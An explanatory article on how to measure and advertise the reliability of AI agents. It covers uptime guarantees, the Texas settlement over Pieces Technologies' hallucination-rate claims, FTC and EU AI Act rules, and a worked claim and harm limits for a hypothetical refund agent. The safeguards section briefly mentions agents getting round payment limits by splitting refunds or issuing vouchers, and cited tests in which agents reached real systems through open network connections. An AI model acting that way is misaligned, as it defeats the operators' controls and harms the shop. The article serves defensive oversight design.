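Sellers of hosted software often promise that the service will respond for a set share of each month, and credit the customer if it falls short. A promise of 99.9% uptime allows 43 minutes of downtime a month. These agreements typically cover errors and timeouts, so an agent that responds promptly but refunds the wrong customer still counts as available. Uptime still matters for agents because a single task can involve many calls to a model. If a task needs 30 calls, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of getting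 no response, 3% of tasks will include at least one unanswered call. If the downtime comes in a few long outages instead, the share of affected tasks will be closer to 0.1%.

A seller who offers a guarantee promises to pay money if the agent fails. If the seller charges $1 per conversation and refunds the fee whenever the agent fails, a 5% failure rate costs only 5% of revenue. The seller could offer that guarantee without measuring the failure rate.

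Insurance can be more informative, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover 100,000 tasks and pays $1,000 for each serious failure. To break even, it must expect no more than 50 payments, or one per 2,000 tasks. But it pays only for covered failures that someone notices and reports, so the true failure rate could be much higher.

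### A claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000

The best-documented dispute over a very low advertised error rate concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for staff. The software writes text and takes no actions, but the same statistics apply to agents.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. It gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model, and said that it guaranteed the low rate by contract. Its later advertising put the severe rate at less than 1 per 100,000, a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical"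 rate below 0.001%, which is the same number. (The 2023 announcement printed its rate as "<.001", meaning 0.1%. Adding a percent sign would make it a hundred times smaller, so it is safer to write such rates as one in so many.)

Texas investigated the claims and settled with the company in September 2024. According to the Texas Attorney General's announcement (2024), the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, but the announcement gives no corrected rate. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate. Pieces also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for the severity of such errors. Two companies could therefore report different rates of severe errors for identical summaries.

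To support a claimed rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations, or about 474,000 with only one among them. It had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so the difficulty would have been checking enough of them. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A clinician looking only for severe errors might be faster, but would have to be hundreds of times faster to make the task practical.

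An automated detector could reduce the work by letting clinicians check only the summaries it flags. Suppose it catches at least 90% of severe hallucinations and flags 1% of all summaries. Because it could miss up to a tenth of the errors, the number of summaries needed rises to about 333,000. Clinicians would check about 3,300 of them, taking around 5,100 hours.

The company would also have to show that the detector is this good. If the detector caught all of 29 known severe hallucinations, and those 29 were typical, that would be enough for 95% confidence. But if only one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, the company would have to search about 2.9 million summaries to find 29 natural examples. Testers could plant errors instead, but planted errors may be easier to detect.

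The summaries in the 2023 announcement were also not independent, because there were about 14 for each patient. An old mistake in a patient's record can cause the same error in every new summary. In the worst case, all of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together. A million summaries without a severe hallucination would then count as only 72,000 tests and support an upper limit of about 1 in 24,000 on the rate of severe hallucinations.

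Pieces also listed human supervision among its methods for keeping the rate low. If people corrected errors before the company counted them, the rate measures the software and its supervisors together. A customer who supervises the software less should then expect more errors.

### Accuracy claims under the law

The Texas settlement involves no financial penalty. For five years, Pieces must disclose what any advertised accuracy metric means and how it calculated the figure, according to The HIPAA Journal. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products. A hospital would still need the sample size and the uncertainty to judge how far to trust a figure.

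Under the FTC's final order of August 2025, Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its AI detection products only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The order does not settle what evidence is sufficient for other AI products. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the standards are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

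In 2026 the FTC proposed a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy", which warns companies that they may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Despite its title, the statement does not provide rules on error rates.

States continue to apply their general consumer protection laws to AI companies. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe. Those suits concern safety claims, but Texas used the same kind of law against Pieces over its claimed error rate.

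Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Recital 74 of the Act urges providers to present this information clearly and without misleading statements.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties would probably apply to an agent that assesses job applicants in interviews, because Annex III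 includes recruitment, but probably not to an agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and requires no confidence bound. It leaves measurement methods to later work, and most of the supporting technical standards are unfinished. The European Parliament lists one harmonised standard, on quality management, published by October 2026. A provider could therefore declare an accuracy figure from a small or unrepresentative test and appear to meet the wording on disclosure, though a regulator might still find the figure misleading.

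### What records of use can add

Sellers also advertise experience, for example that an agent has handled ten million conversations. Real users make requests that no tester would think of, but a record of use can support a claimed failure rate only if it counts both the failures and the tasks.

Public incident reports don't show how much the products were used. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares and a Deloitte Australia report with a fabricated court quotation. They use such cases to classify the causes of failure, but decline to calculate rates. Suppose an incident database receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next. If use of the products tripled and people reported the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same, either the failure rate doubled or people became twice as likely to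 report failures.

Companies' internal records are more complete, but they often concern the computers that run a model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 severe incidents in a Microsoft system that serves AI models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs a model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. In about 74% of all the incidents, the system returned a general server error. These records can help engineers estimate how often an agent will get no answer from its model, but not how often it will make a bad decision, because a call that approves a wrong refund looks like any other successful call.

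The safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a component as "proven in use" only if its function is limited and clearly specified, and they have documented experience with the specific configuration. The earlier conditions of use must also be the same as the new ones or close enough, and testing and analysis must support the operating record.

An agent with ten million conversations over two years might have had a new version every month, leaving only about 400,000 conversations with the current one. If the seller had checked all of these and found no serious failures, the result would support an upper limit on the serious failure rate of about 1 in 134,000 conversations, assuming the conversations were independent. If the seller instead learns about failures only from complaints, and one customer in 20 complains after a serious failure, then no complaints in 400,000 conversations would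 support a limit of only about 1 in 6,700. The seller would also need evidence for the one-in-20 figure, since customers can't complain about failures they never notice.

Waymo's published safety record is a better model for sellers of agents than the disengagement counts in California's test reports, because crashes are easier to define and harder to overlook. The company reports the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, counts crashes by severity, and compares the rates with those of human drivers in the places where it operates. The comparison still needs care, because people don't report every minor crash and Waymo's cars may use different roads from the average driver.

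Waymo's record spans many software releases, so it would not meet the proven-in-use condition that the evidence come from a specific configuration. It describes how the fleet has performed while Waymo kept updating the software. Using the record to predict how the next release will perform means assuming that Waymo's testing will continue to catch bad updates.

A seller of refund agents could publish a similar comparison with human staff. Reviewers would grade a random sample of cases from each without knowing who had handled them. If the agent made fewer serious errors, the seller could say so without claiming a very low error rate. The two samples would have to contain similar requests, because a company may give the easy ones to the agent and the difficult ones to people.

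### What a complete claim contains

Zhao proposes a form for reliability claims about language model services. Each claim includes the users it covers, the unit of service, the severity of failure, an upper bound on the failure rate, the confidence in that bound and the version of the service. It also includes how long the claim is valid and which changes would end it early. He would consider the form successful if independent assessors could reconstruct the same claim from it.

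In his billing example, the limit for serious failures is 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, and a larger test might have shown it. If the operator had planned 1,500 conversations and found the same 1.8%, the upper bound would have been 2.47%.

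The table below applies the form to a hypothetical refund agent. Its seller drew 3,000 requests at random from one shop's logs, tested the agent on them independently, and found four serious failures.

| Element | Claim for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers of one online shop who request refunds in English by chat, with the mix of requests seen from August to October 2026 |
| Unit of service | One refund request, from the first message until the agent pays, refuses or hands over, or the customer stops replying for a week |
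| Serious failure | Payment to the wrong person, a payment wrong by more than $20, refusal of a valid refund, disclosure of account details, or a false statement that the shop has paid |
| Bound | At most 0.31% of requests end in a serious failure |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided |
| Configuration | Version 4.2, with a fixed model, prompt, set of tools and refund limit, and no memory between requests |
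| Validity | Until 31 March 2027, or until the configuration or the mix of requests changes materially |

The bound comes from the same binomial calculation as the test plans for a chosen number of failures. With four failures in 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.305%, which the seller should round up. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 requests a month would have about 31 serious failures a month. Many buyers would find that number easier to use than a percentage.

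The seller can't truthfully advertise the agent as "99.9% reliable" on this evidence. The agent avoided serious failure on 99.87% of the test requests, which rounds to 99.9%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 99.69%. The test doesn't rule out 99.9% either, because an agent with a serious failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have four or more serious failures in 3,000 requests about 35% of the time. A test with four serious failures would need about 9,150 requests in total to support the claim.

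A truthful short version would be "In a test of 3,000 refund requests from one shop, version 4.2 made four serious errors." It needs a link to the full claim, because most readers wouldn't know what counts as a serious error. The seller should also publish the number of tests and failures for each type of request, so that other shops can weight the results by their own mix of requests.

### How the refund claim can weaken

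The 0.31% bound holds only if the seller found every serious failure among the 3,000 requests. If the judge finds only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 0.38%. The seller would have to establish the detection rate by expert review.

The requests may also be related. For example, many may come from customers who bought the same faulty product, and the agent may tend to handle all of these correctly or all of them wrongly. If the 3,000 requests carry only as much information as 1,500 independent ones, the evidence is roughly equivalent to two failures in 1,500, and the bound rises to 0.42%. With both problems, it is about 0.52%.

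The mix of requests could change after Christmas, when customers return gifts. Suppose partial refunds made up 300 of the test requests and three of the four failures. In that case, the agent failed on 1% of partial refunds and about 0.04% of other requests. If partial refunds grow from 10% to 30% of requests, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.13% to 0.33%. That is above the old upper bound, even before the seller allows for sampling error.

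The claim no longer applies once the product switches to a new model, although the seller can still publish the old result with its version number. If the seller buys its model from a company that may change it without notice, the seller should regularly check for changes in behaviour and include those checks in the claim. Customers also need to know which version they are using to tell whether the claim applies to them.

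### Limiting harm when failures still happen

In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. A seller would need about 3,000 to 300,000 independent tests without a failure to support such figures directly. Rabanser and colleagues expect less of tools whose output a person reviews. A seller who can't show a very low failure rate may still be able to show that failures do limited harm.

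Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If the refund agent can pay at most $500 per request and its failure rate is at most 0.31%, the expected loss from wrong payments is at most $1.55 per request, or $15,500 for 10,000 requests. Lowering the limit to $50 would reduce the maximum expected loss for 10,000 requests to $1,550, but people would have to handle every larger refund.

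A daily spending cap limits losses even when the failure rate is unknown. If the payment system stops all refunds by the agent after a total of $5,000 in one day, an attacker who finds a way to trigger wrong refunds can't take more than that in a day. The cap would still allow losses of $150,000 in a 30-day month, so somebody has to investigate whenever the agent reaches it. Attackers could also use up the cap to block refunds for honest customers.

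These limits work only if something outside the model enforces them. Pan and colleagues advise restricting an agent's authority "as if it were an untrusted service account", with independent checks that it cannot disable. Engineers also need to confirm that the agent can't get around a payment limit by splitting a refund, issuing vouchers or sending a replacement product. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents reached real systems through network connections left open by mistake. Engineers should therefore test the limits in the system that customers will use.

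Reversal can recover some losses, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's account details. If the shop discovers 90% of wrong refunds in time and recovers 80% of the money from those, it gets back 72% of its loss. The seller would need records of how quickly staff discover errors and how much money they recover. Practice cases can test whether the reversal process works, but only real cases can show whether customers return the money.

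Human review can stop errors before they cause harm. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong refunds, the rate of wrong refunds falls by 90%. However, reviewers may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if they read only its summary of the conversation. If they always repeat the agent's mistake on half of the wrong refunds, review can't reduce the rate by more than half. Zhao cites an experiment in which people overlooked some errors by language models, particularly on difficult questions. Staying attentive is also hard for reviewers, since the refund agent made only one serious error per 750 requests.

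The shop could have people review only payments above $100, giving them more time for each one. It would be riskier to choose cases by the agent's confidence. On one benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most of the models they had tested by early 2026, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Newer models may do better, but a seller who relies on an agent's confidence would have to test it on the kind of requests the agent will handle.

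To claim credit for these safeguards, a seller needs records of how they performed. Pan and colleagues recommend logs that link each task to the configuration, the tools used, the permissions checked, any human intervention, the external effects and the recovery. From these logs, an assessor can calculate the share of unsafe actions the safeguards stopped in time and how often they blocked legitimate ones. Wrong payments that everybody missed won't appear in the logs as errors, so the assessor also has to audit a random sample of completed refunds.

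Testers can directly measure how often human reviewers catch errors by planting realistic wrong refunds among the reviewers' cases and cancelling any that are approved. If reviewers block 40 out of 50, the seller can be 95% confident that they catch at least 68% of errors of that kind, and so miss at most 32%. Multiplying this by the 0.31% bound gives an upper bound of just under 0.1% on the rate of wrong payments that get past review. Confidence in the combined bound would be at least 90%, because either of the original bounds could be wrong. The combined bound would apply only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the agent's own and the reviewers checked every payment as carefully as they did in the test.
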